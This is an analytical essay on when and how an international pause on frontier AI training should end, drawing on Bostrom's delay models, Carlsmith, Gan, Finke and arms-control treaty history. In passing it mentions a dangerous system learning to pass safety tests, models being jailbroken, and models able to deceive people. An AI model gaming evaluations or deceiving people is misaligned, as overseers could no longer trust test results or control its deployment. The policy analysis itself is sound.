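Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that the speed of safety research changes. Before AGI exists (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), researchers have to study weaker systems, and he tries progress rates of 5% and 10% a year. Once developers have built AGI but not yet released it at scale, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. He assumes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for about 0.3 years, and by 25% a year for another year. Progress slows to 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and to 2% from then on, because researchers have already solved the easier problems.

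If AGI were available today and progress in the third stage were 5% a year, the best pause before release would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%. If AGI arrived in 20 years, after steady progress of 10% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for any initial risk of 50% or more. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios, he finds it best to speed up the arrival of AGI and spend some of the time saved on a pause before release.

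The figures 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in these results because he assumed that progress slows at those points. In his model, people should stop waiting when research becomes much less productive, but the dates come from his assumptions. Even after a short pause, launching would be risky. At the assumed rates, an initial risk of 50% would still be about 26% after 1.3 years, and launching then would be best only because further research would reduce the risk so slowly.

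Bostrom also varies the death rate during the pause. If the rate doubled because weaker AI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause at 20% risk in the first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medical advances nearly eliminated ordinary deaths, the best pause at 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future at only 1.5% a year.

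#### Testing during the wait

In his last model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows the initial risk. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system every time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and a system with risk r fails the test with probability r. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

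Before the first test, the average of the seven possible risks is 50%. A pass makes the lower risks more likely and reduces the average to about 20%, while a failure raises it to about 80%. A single test is too crude to distinguish moderate risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight. Several results are more informative, assuming a dangerous system cannot learn to pass.

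Bostrom compares using tests to decide when to launch with the best fixed delay for someone who has no tests. In his first scenario, the fixed delay is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is 22.9%. With tests, the average wait rises to 5.05 years and the risk falls to 20.6%. That average wait ranges from 1.4 years if the actual initial risk was 1% to 8.9 years if it was 99%. In his second scenario, where later progress is faster, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall result is still better because people no longer wait years for a system that was fairly safe from the beginning.

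The best plan is therefore a policy for responding to evidence rather than a single date. The gains in these examples are small, at 3.6% and 3.0% of the value Bostrom is trying to maximise, but his tests are infrequent and weak. He adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A government that has already promised a restart may be unwilling to do so.

### Future generations and Carlsmith's break-even rates

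The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his readers have to decide whether a pause should end at a 20% risk of extinction, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Many people alive today care about that too, and a calculation of their own remaining years leaves it out.

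Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls ignoring future people here "a morally glaring omission". For individuals, he uses the actual death rate, about 0.75% a year. For civilisation, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

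Research would easily pass this test in the early years of the example above. Cutting a 50% risk by 18% in the first year lowers it by 9 percentage points, many times what Carlsmith requires. The true requirement is even lower when the risk is high, because the formula includes the factor (1 − r). At a 50% risk and a 0.75% death rate, waiting breaks even at a reduction of less than 0.4 points a year. Carlsmith thinks such progress would be quite easy to sustain for several years, though perhaps not for decades, and expects a well-coordinated world to delay superintelligence for at least several years.

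Giving weight to future generations does not justify waiting for certainty. Some supporters of a pause would continue it even at a risk of 1% or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety. Carlsmith objects that this ignores both the danger of waiting and how quickly the risk is falling. With m at 0.1% and k at 0.2, the simple model supports waiting until the risk is 0.5%. If k drops to 0.01, the stopping point rises to 9%, because each year of research reduces the risk only slightly. A fixed limit of 1% would end the pause too early in the first case and much too late in the second.

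Nobody knows whether 0.1% a year is the right figure for civilisation's background risk. Carlsmith suggests that biological risks may increase as AI spreads the ability to create pathogens, and that the years after a successful launch could also be dangerous. If the background risk were 1% a year, the best wait in the example would still be 12 years, down from 23, as long as research kept up its pace.

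The two errors also affect different people. A late restart is worst for people who are old or ill and may die before they benefit, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off is a reason to launch sooner. A catastrophe after an early restart would also kill young people who could have waited. Deciding when to restart therefore means judging how much risk some people should bear for the benefit of others.

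### Danger from having a system and danger from advancing

In the models above, all the danger comes from a single launch, but some of it may come from AI systems that people already use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides the chance of losing control of AI into two parts. State hazard comes from systems already in use and accumulates every month they keep running. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

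Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of a catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the existing models are still running. In a slowdown, developers still pass through the same levels, so total step hazard stays the same unless they learn something along the way, and total state hazard rises because they spend more time at each level.

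State hazard therefore makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose the models in use at the start of a pause carry a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a later, safe superintelligence would remove it. The total background risk to civilisation is then 0.6% a year instead of 0.1%, and the best wait in the example falls from 23 years to 14. Regulators could also reduce this hazard by restricting the most dangerous uses of existing models or withdrawing a model, which would make a longer halt on training safer. Restarting only to train a slightly stronger model would probably raise the state hazard, so the hazard would no longer be a reason to restart.

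*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a related argument for moving quickly. It finds that accelerating technology in general can lower the total chance of a catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to spend more on safety. But this result applies to an acceleration that affects all technologies equally. A halt on frontier training that allows safety research to continue changes the balance between the two, so the result does not count against such a halt, though it is a better argument against a pause that stops both.

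### What a pause is for

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asks what a pause is for. In the simple model the answer has to be k, because if the risk does not fall during the pause, waiting only adds danger and the decision will be just as hard at the end. Supporters therefore need to explain who will do which research, on which models, and with how much computing power.

The AI Futures Project's option of reserving all compute for customers does badly on this test because it leaves none for safety research. It stops step hazard but builds no new protection inside the companies, so it can do little more than allow time to write rules. Gan distinguishes this option from a pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety. That kind of pause can produce the research that the models in this section assume.

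Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, and shows how much depends on that figure. In his scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, developers at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control on the way. A regulator wants to limit the hazard to about 1% a month. The final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If a company devotes all its compute to this work and research is as productive as Gan assumes, that takes 17.2 months. The regulator can allow 30 months in total, the original 18 plus a year before a rival catches up. If research is only half as productive, the safety work alone takes more than 34 months, and the regulator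 has to give up either the safety limit or the deadline.

Research might also stall. Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from could apply to today's models too, if the dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger ones. Suppose the risk in the simple model falls from 50% to 18% over five years and then stays there because researchers need a better model to make further progress. It is then best to restart after five years, whether m is 0.75% or 0.1%, because waiting another 18 years would not make future generations any safer.

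Developers could then train one slightly stronger model, stop again and study it, rather than go straight to superintelligence at an 18% risk. If the current methods of building AI looked hopeless, governments could keep the pause and look for others. Carlsmith mentions the proposal to use the time to enhance human abilities, so that more capable people could work on the problem later. He thinks the main purpose of the time gained is alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI agents, and prefers rules that allow it.

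The evidence that existing models are enough is mixed. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, agents made rapid progress on supervising stronger models, but the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale systems. Gan notes that Amodei thinks current models have made safety research much more productive, but points out that regulators have no figure for this gain. A pause would at least let people measure it. If a year of well-funded research produced no reduction in risk that outside experts could recognise, this would be a good reason to change the research or allow a small step forward, rather than extend the same pause unchanged.

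### Pausing late or early

If safety research is much more productive with a stronger model to study, it makes sense to delay the pause until such a model exists. People call this a surgical pause: developers continue until their systems are close to being dangerous, then stop for a limited time and use that time as intensively as possible. Bostrom gives the most detailed case for it. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year just after AGI becomes available, compared with 5% or 10% before, so a month's pause then reduces risk far more than a month's pause earlier. He also worries that people who see an early pause achieve nothing will refuse to pause later, one of many ways he thinks a pause could backfire.

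Bostrom recommends pausing after developers have trained the system and before they release it at scale, when most of the step hazard has already occurred. Most treaties propose a somewhat different kind of pause. A company could pause in this way by itself if it were far enough ahead, but Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is a few months. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period if they were level when dangerous systems were about to appear.

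A surgical pause also requires people to recognise the right moment, and progress may be fastest when precise timing matters most. In Gan's scenario, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, until it runs ten times as fast as it did at the beginning with the same compute. Compute also grows. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, his equations imply that developers have covered only 18% of the distance after nine months, and cover the last quarter in the final month. A regulator who needed a month to confirm a warning and issue an order could miss the whole period in which the pause was supposed to happen.

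Gan shows that an early pause can also be productive when a company first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path. If its compute doubles every six months, then after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of its compute to develop at the original speed, instead of half, and can spend more of the rest on safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan can meet both the safety limit and the deadline, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two. The plan depends on early findings still being useful for later models. If they lose much of their value, early research has to be more productive to give the same guarantee. But a late pause cannot undo danger that people have already faced.

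Carlsmith adds that the background risk may be higher later, which is another reason to pause early. If slightly stronger models make it much easier to build biological weapons, stopping just after their release means waiting in a more dangerous world. The best time to pause would be before their release, even if that left researchers with weaker systems to study.

All of these arguments assume that the pause can last as long as people want, but waits of 13 or 23 years may not be possible. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Such progress would let violators catch up with fewer and fewer chips. Carlsmith expects it to slow during a pause, but he still doubts that a pause could last for decades and thinks a few years is more realistic.

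Even a shorter pause would help a lot. In the simple model with a 0.75% death rate, waiting three years raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 71%, which is more than half the gain from the ideal 13-year wait. If only a few years are available, governments could use a resumable pause to divide them. They could use a short early halt to set up inspections and find out how productive safety research is, then allow a limited restart and keep most of the time for stronger models. This would be less precise than a surgical pause, but governments would not have to choose the right month at the first attempt. Carlsmith favours something similar, in which restrictions apply again at each new level of capability, and the decision to continue depends on the benefits and harms of further delay at that point.

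## Setting a restart date in advance

If governments can sustain a pause for only a few years, the simplest way to end it is to write a restart date into the agreement, on which the pause ends unless the parties extend it. The agreement also needs a default rule for what happens if the date arrives and the parties cannot agree. No government has set a restart date for AI, so most of the evidence comes from arms control treaties, whose negotiators have argued about expiry and withdrawal for about a century.

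### Why a date makes signing easier

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, to be permanent. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how other countries resisted. A West German official feared that the treaty would make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology. Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field changing so quickly and unpredictably, and Italy's representative warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. The superpowers settled for 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. By then the European allies had received military help and security guarantees, and they no longer objected. In 1995 the parties agreed without a vote to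 extend the treaty indefinitely.

Governments would probably have the same worries about an AI pause, since they cannot know who will gain from it in ten years. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found that the typical one has a finite duration. She argues that when states are very uncertain about the consequences of cooperating, they often find it too risky to sign anything without a time limit. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, her earlier formal model, similarly finds that the greater the uncertainty, the more states want a short agreement that they can renegotiate. Her sample of agreements includes only those that entered into force, so it cannot show how many negotiations failed for lack of a time limit. The NPT is more direct evidence, because the two most powerful countries wanted a permanent treaty and had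 to give way.

A restart date also limits the harm if the pause turns out to be a mistake. Suppose, in the simple model used earlier, that safety research achieves nothing and the risk from a restart stays at 50%. With a background death rate of 0.75% a year, a five-year pause lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 48%. If nobody can end the pause for 20 years, the chance falls to 43%.

A restart date forces governments to review the pause, an awkward discussion that officials could otherwise postpone for as long as nothing goes wrong. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, lasted 15 years. Article XVII required the two countries to meet at least a year before the treaty expired to consider an extension (US State Department, *START Treaty*).

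### Why the date may come at the wrong time

A government that sets a restart date five years ahead is guessing how quickly safety research will progress, because the pause ends on that date however much risk remains. In the simple model, if the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it at a rate of 0.5 a year, the risk after five years is 4%. At a rate of 0.2 it is 18%, and at 0.05 it is still 39%.

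Developers can also use the pause to prepare for its end. If better methods tripled the effect of a training run each year, as in the earlier hypothetical, one run after a five-year pause would be equivalent to 243 (3⁵) old ones. Unless the agreement also limits chip production, companies can buy chips for inference and switch them to training on the restart date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who are confident the parties will not renew the agreement can use the time before it expires to prepare. The parties might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

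The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set a restart date. With a few exceptions, it prohibited the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy from starting to build capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years from November 1921. Before this pause ended, the five countries agreed in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, to start no replacements until the end of 1936. Governments had postponed the restart date once, but Britain was still ready when it came. It began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the ban ended, so its navy must have designed them while the ban was in force.

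Finke also expects the end of an agreement to give companies and other interested groups a date to organise their lobbying around. New START, a successor to the nuclear treaty START, entered into force in 2011 and was due to expire in 2021. Whether to extend it was already beginning to dominate public discussion once both countries had made the required reductions in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). An AI company with billions of dollars of idle training hardware would care much more about whether a pause was extended than most people did about missile limits.

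The effects of a restart date depend largely on whether people believe it. If they do, governments will sign more readily, but developers will also prepare more for the restart, for example by stockpiling chips. If everyone expects the parties to extend the pause, developers have little reason to stockpile, but the date does little to reassure reluctant governments. Negotiators can reduce the incentive to stockpile by making the restart gradual, so that the company with the most chips cannot use them all at once.

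### Finke's comparison of seven endings

Finke's paper is the fullest comparison so far of ways to end an AI pause. He assumes a compute cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which the parties raise in steps once some condition is met. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement, and the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. Some countries outside the agreement can develop frontier AI to a small but significant extent, and no party can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a country's reputation. Finke also assumes that the signatories take the danger from AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from unrestricted development.

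He is deliberately pessimistic about enforcement, but he assumes governments take the danger more seriously than they do as of late 2026. He thinks this is reasonable because governments would be unlikely to negotiate such an agreement otherwise.

Finke judges each kind of ending by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. **Accuracy:** whether the pause ends when the danger has actually fallen, even if companies try to meet the condition without reducing the danger, or someone tries to keep the pause going after it has become safe to end.
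2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country can still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
3. **Verifiability:** whether all the parties can tell that the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent:** whether similar endings have worked in other treaties.

The order depends on what governments believe. If they see greater danger in AI, Finke expects them to care less about the last three criteria. If they expect greater benefits, accuracy matters more, because they lose more by restarting at the wrong time. These are his grades:

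| Ending | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated ending, so all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date, with a vote on extension | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one country after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Enough progress in safety research and in society's preparations | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
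| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
| No serious incidents involving existing AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Finke's grades are his own judgements, and some are debatable. He grades the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but he also notes that people may disagree about whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused an incident, and that someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause one deliberately. A database he cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the parties would have to agree on how many incidents were too many. Even a year with few or no incidents involving existing models would reveal little about the danger of stronger ones.

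A global project gets a high grade for verifiability because anyone can see whether it exists. But it would need exceptional cooperation between governments. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the pause by refusing. The project would also have to decide when to stop and restart its own work.

A fixed date does well on every criterion except accuracy, which Finke considers the most important. He therefore recommends using the date as a deadline for agreeing on a better way to end the pause. During a five-year pause, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose restart conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties accepted the conditions, these would govern the rest of the pause. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.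 A country could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The idea of settling the conditions later comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose the limits on the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. By then the parties would also know how the pause had affected safety research.

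Finke specifies who has to approve the conditions but is less clear about what happens if the parties cannot agree on either the conditions or an extension. He writes that the agreement should end after five years, so it would presumably lapse. A government that wants to resume training could reject every proposal from the new organisation and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. That would prevent a small country from blocking agreement in this way, but not the United States or China if both belonged to the group.

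### How much notice a country should give

Finke derives his four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the compute cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. According to the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, while the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility took about four. Finke uses the shorter figure.

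This leaves no time for the signatories to discover what is happening. Suppose the outsider takes b months to build, a signatory needs d months to notice and give notice, and the notice period is n months. If the signatory already has a data centre and both countries need equally long to train a model, the signatory starts first only if:

d + n < b

If the notice period and the construction time were both four months, the signatory would have to give notice before the outsider began construction to start training first. If it took two months to detect the construction, it would start training two months after the outsider. If construction took 12 months, the signatory could take almost eight months to detect it and still start first.

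The comparison is slightly unfair to Finke, because his outsider has only enough chips for a run at the cap, and signatories may train up to the cap without leaving. The outsider gets ahead only when it passes the cap. If a run at the cap takes four months, a signatory that has already trained a model to the cap and can continue from its saved weights has a four-month head start. A four-month notice period then works as long as the signatory acts within four months of the start of construction.

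The level of the cap matters more. Finke assumes a cap equal to roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 100 H100 chips could reach in four months at the speed used earlier. Running 100 chips doesn't require building a large data centre, so governments could learn almost nothing from construction times about how long they had. Finke notes that his figure would have to change if the smallest restricted facility became easier to build, or if monitoring let the signatories predict what outsiders would do.

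His scenario also considers only a signatory that leaves to defend itself. The country that gives notice may instead be about to start a race, in which case the others need a longer warning. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes a right to leave as insurance that makes it easier to join, and a long notice period as a way to discourage sudden opportunistic exits. But easy exit may also weaken what countries agree to. In the formal model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility that a country will leave reduces the best initial level of cooperation.

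Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year the country would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI, and the remaining parties could take protective action if it tried to do so later. Article XV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has nearly the same rule. Under these terms, a country can leave the organisation but cannot resume frontier training. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Few governments with a frontier AI industry would find this attractive because, as in Finke's scenario, they would have given up the means to respond if an outsider threatened to overtake them.

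A long notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. Countries could not leave the Paris Agreement during its first three years, and then had to give a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The United States rejoined after 107 days. If the agreement had required only four months' notice, he could have completed the withdrawal in his first year.

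Negotiators also need to prevent a country from using up its notice period in advance. The NPT requires three months' notice, not six, as Finke writes. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it had only one day of notice left. Many countries still do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that a country that suspends its notice must start the notice period again.

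The Washington Naval Treaty had separate rules for emergencies and for leaving. According to its text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a country could call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its security, and could suspend most of its obligations during a war. Otherwise it could not leave before the end of 1936, and had to give two years' notice. An AI agreement could similarly give the parties a quick procedure for raising the compute cap together if an outsider came close to it, and require a country that wanted to leave for any other reason to wait at least a year.

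### Who gains from deadlock

Suppose two countries, A and B, have paused for five years. A has the better AI companies and would gain 4 units from a restart, while B would lose 10, mainly because the systems are still dangerous. Together they would lose 6, so they should continue the pause.

If the pause lapses unless both countries renew it, A can refuse to renew. To save the pause, B has to offer A something worth at least 4, such as chips or a trade concession, and would be willing to offer up to 10. If the pause continues unless both countries end it, A would have to offer B at least 10 for its consent. A restart is worth only 4 to A, so A won't make that offer and the pause continues.

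Now suppose that safety research has succeeded. A would gain 10 from a restart, and B would lose 4 because it would fall further behind. Together they would gain 6, so they should restart. Under the lapse rule, they do, and B gets no compensation. Under the continuation rule, B can hold up the restart until A gives it compensation worth between 4 and 10, perhaps by sharing the new models.

When the countries can bargain, they make the right decision under either rule, and the default only determines who has to pay. When they distrust each other or run out of time, the default determines the result:

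| Situation | Better decision | If the pause lapses by default | If the pause continues by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is unfinished | Continue | Restarts too early | Continues |
| Research has succeeded | Restart | Restarts | Continues too long |

Under the lapse rule, a government also benefits from appearing unconcerned about the danger, because its rival will then concede more to renew the pause. Under the continuation rule, a government that is behind in AI development has an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

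Negotiators have tried several combinations of these rules in arms control:

| Treaty | Duration and default | Notice | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936, then continued until a party gave notice | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936 |
| NPT | 25 years, then a majority decision on the length of an extension | Three months | Still in force, and permanent since 1995 |
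| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| START | 15 years, lapsing unless both parties extended it for five years at a time | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, lapsing unless both parties extended it for up to five years | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

Finke's appendix gives different dates for two of these. Finke writes that Japan ended the naval treaty after 24 years, but the treaty took effect in August 1923 and lasted just over 13. *Time* reported Japan's notice two years before the treaty ended, and by then governments had long expected it. Finke also writes that the two countries renewed New START a month before it expired, but they agreed to the renewal only two days before, on 3 February 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

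New START shows how a lapse rule favours a party that does nothing. Its extension clause, printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, was weaker than START's. It required the two countries to discuss an extension only if one of them raised it, and it provided for a single extension, which they used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, then proposed in September 2025 that both countries observe the main limits for another year after the treaty expired. The United States did not reply, and the limits ended in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By mid-November the treaty still had no replacement, because Trump wanted China to take part and China resisted, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

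Under the naval treaty, by contrast, Japan had to announce two years ahead that it was ending the limits for everyone. This gave the other countries time to prepare and showed who was responsible, but it did not save the treaty. The ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, had no expiry date and lasted 30 years, until the United States decided it needed such defences. A continuation rule therefore protects a pause only to the extent that the withdrawal clause restricts leaving. If A can leave at four months' notice, B can extend the pause by only four months by refusing to end it.

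The NPT let a majority of its parties decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so neither side had this kind of veto. Ending the treaty immediately was not an option. Before the 1995 conference, some countries proposed rolling extensions. With a "green light", the parties would have to vote for each new period, and with a "red light", a new period would begin automatically unless a majority voted to stop. These are the lapse and continuation rules, but applied by a majority. Majority voting works for an agreement with many members of roughly equal importance. If an AI pause depends on the United States and China, neither is likely to let a majority of smaller countries decide for it.

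For two such countries, continuing the pause by default is safer while the danger is high, because restarting too early is harder to undo than pausing too long. But it is harder to get them to sign on to this default, because each can foresee the other vetoing a restart, and a country that has joined has good reason to withdraw. Raising the majority needed for each further extension is one way to make the pause easier to end over time.

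The two countries could also set different defaults for different restrictions. Most of the 1930 naval agreement expired at the end of 1936, but its rules on submarine warfare had no time limit. In an AI agreement, the compute cap could rise by one limited step on the restart date unless both countries extended the pause, while the chip register and inspections would have no expiry date because they need to outlast the pause. START had a single expiry date for its limits and its inspections. Koremenos notes that when it lapsed in 2009, American inspectors could not visit Russian nuclear bases for over a year.

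## Writing restart tests and choosing who judges them

A pause with a fixed restart date ends whether or not developers have learned to build stronger models safely, while a pause with a restart condition needs somebody who can determine whether the condition has been met. Finke compared ways of ending a pause and rated progress in safety research as an accurate basis for lifting one, but only moderately verifiable. Most proposed conditions are a phrase or a short list, and few specify what anyone would have to observe before the pause could end.

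### What would satisfy the proposed conditions

Scher and colleagues leave open the details of lifting their treaty's restrictions, but suggest four conditions. Alignment researchers should have a several-year record of solving problems in their field. Experts should agree that alignment methods work for superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

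To compile the record, someone has to decide when a problem counts as solved. Scher and colleagues note that people can still jailbreak models fairly easily, which means writing prompts that get them to produce what their developers tried to prevent. The record could include a model that paid outside attackers failed to jailbreak for a year. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. A good record with weaker models is therefore indirect evidence about stronger ones, and the pause prevents anyone from collecting direct evidence.

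A survey could measure consensus if the parties agreed on whom to ask and what share was enough. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If consensus required nine in ten experts to put that chance below 10%, the 2023 survey would have fallen short, with 62%.

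The test for misuse controls could be whether a team with a government's resources tries to steal a model's weights and fails. RAND judges that the strictest protection against such theft is not currently possible, which suggests that passing this test could take years. If a restart depends on a joint project, anyone can see whether the project exists, but not whether it is cautious enough. Governments may also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. If there were six conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all six in that time would be about 26%.

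The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supported it. The words "will be done" make the first condition demanding, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every developer would use it. Public support could be measured by a referendum, a vote in parliament or a series of opinion polls, and the statement does not specify which countries' publics count. The prohibition would cover only superintelligence, so governments could allow some frontier training to resume while it remained in place.

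PauseAI, a campaign group, wants training of the most powerful general AI systems to stop until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. Knowing how to build them safely is an easier condition to meet than a consensus that they will be built safely. But democratic control is harder to meet than either, since a strict reading would require China to change its political system before the pause could end. A looser reading might accept oversight by an international body that answers to governments, which would be easier to achieve, but that is hardly what most people mean by democratic.

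### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act requires

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the text of their bill on 23 September 2026, and its condition for ending the pause is much easier to observe. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the pause on advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a regulator that is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the department would have to be fully staffed. A department can start work years before it is fully staffed, so the choice between these versions could matter more than any technical test.

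None of these events would show that AI had become safer. The Act's pause gives the government time to create a regulator, which would then judge the safety of each model individually. Companies would submit plans before developing a model and need approval before releasing it to the public. If the department wrote weak rules, the pause would still end on schedule, with the risk unchanged.

The bill would also ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, and this ban would continue after the pause. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the bill's own sponsors describe today's models as able to automate such research. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were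 improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The Reason piece argues that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" requires no such judgement.

This makes the ban's restart test harder to pass than the pause's. A developer would have to show that its new model had none of the listed traits, including the ability to deceive people, which a chatbot that can write a convincing lie arguably already has. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but testers can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

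The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, but that version would also require someone to decide what counts as better control.

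### Coordinated pausing among companies

The most detailed procedure for stopping and restarting comes from before any of these proposals. In September 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described how AI companies could respond when one of them discovered a dangerous model. It has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
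2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. Investigators contain the model and find out why it failed, while the developer tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

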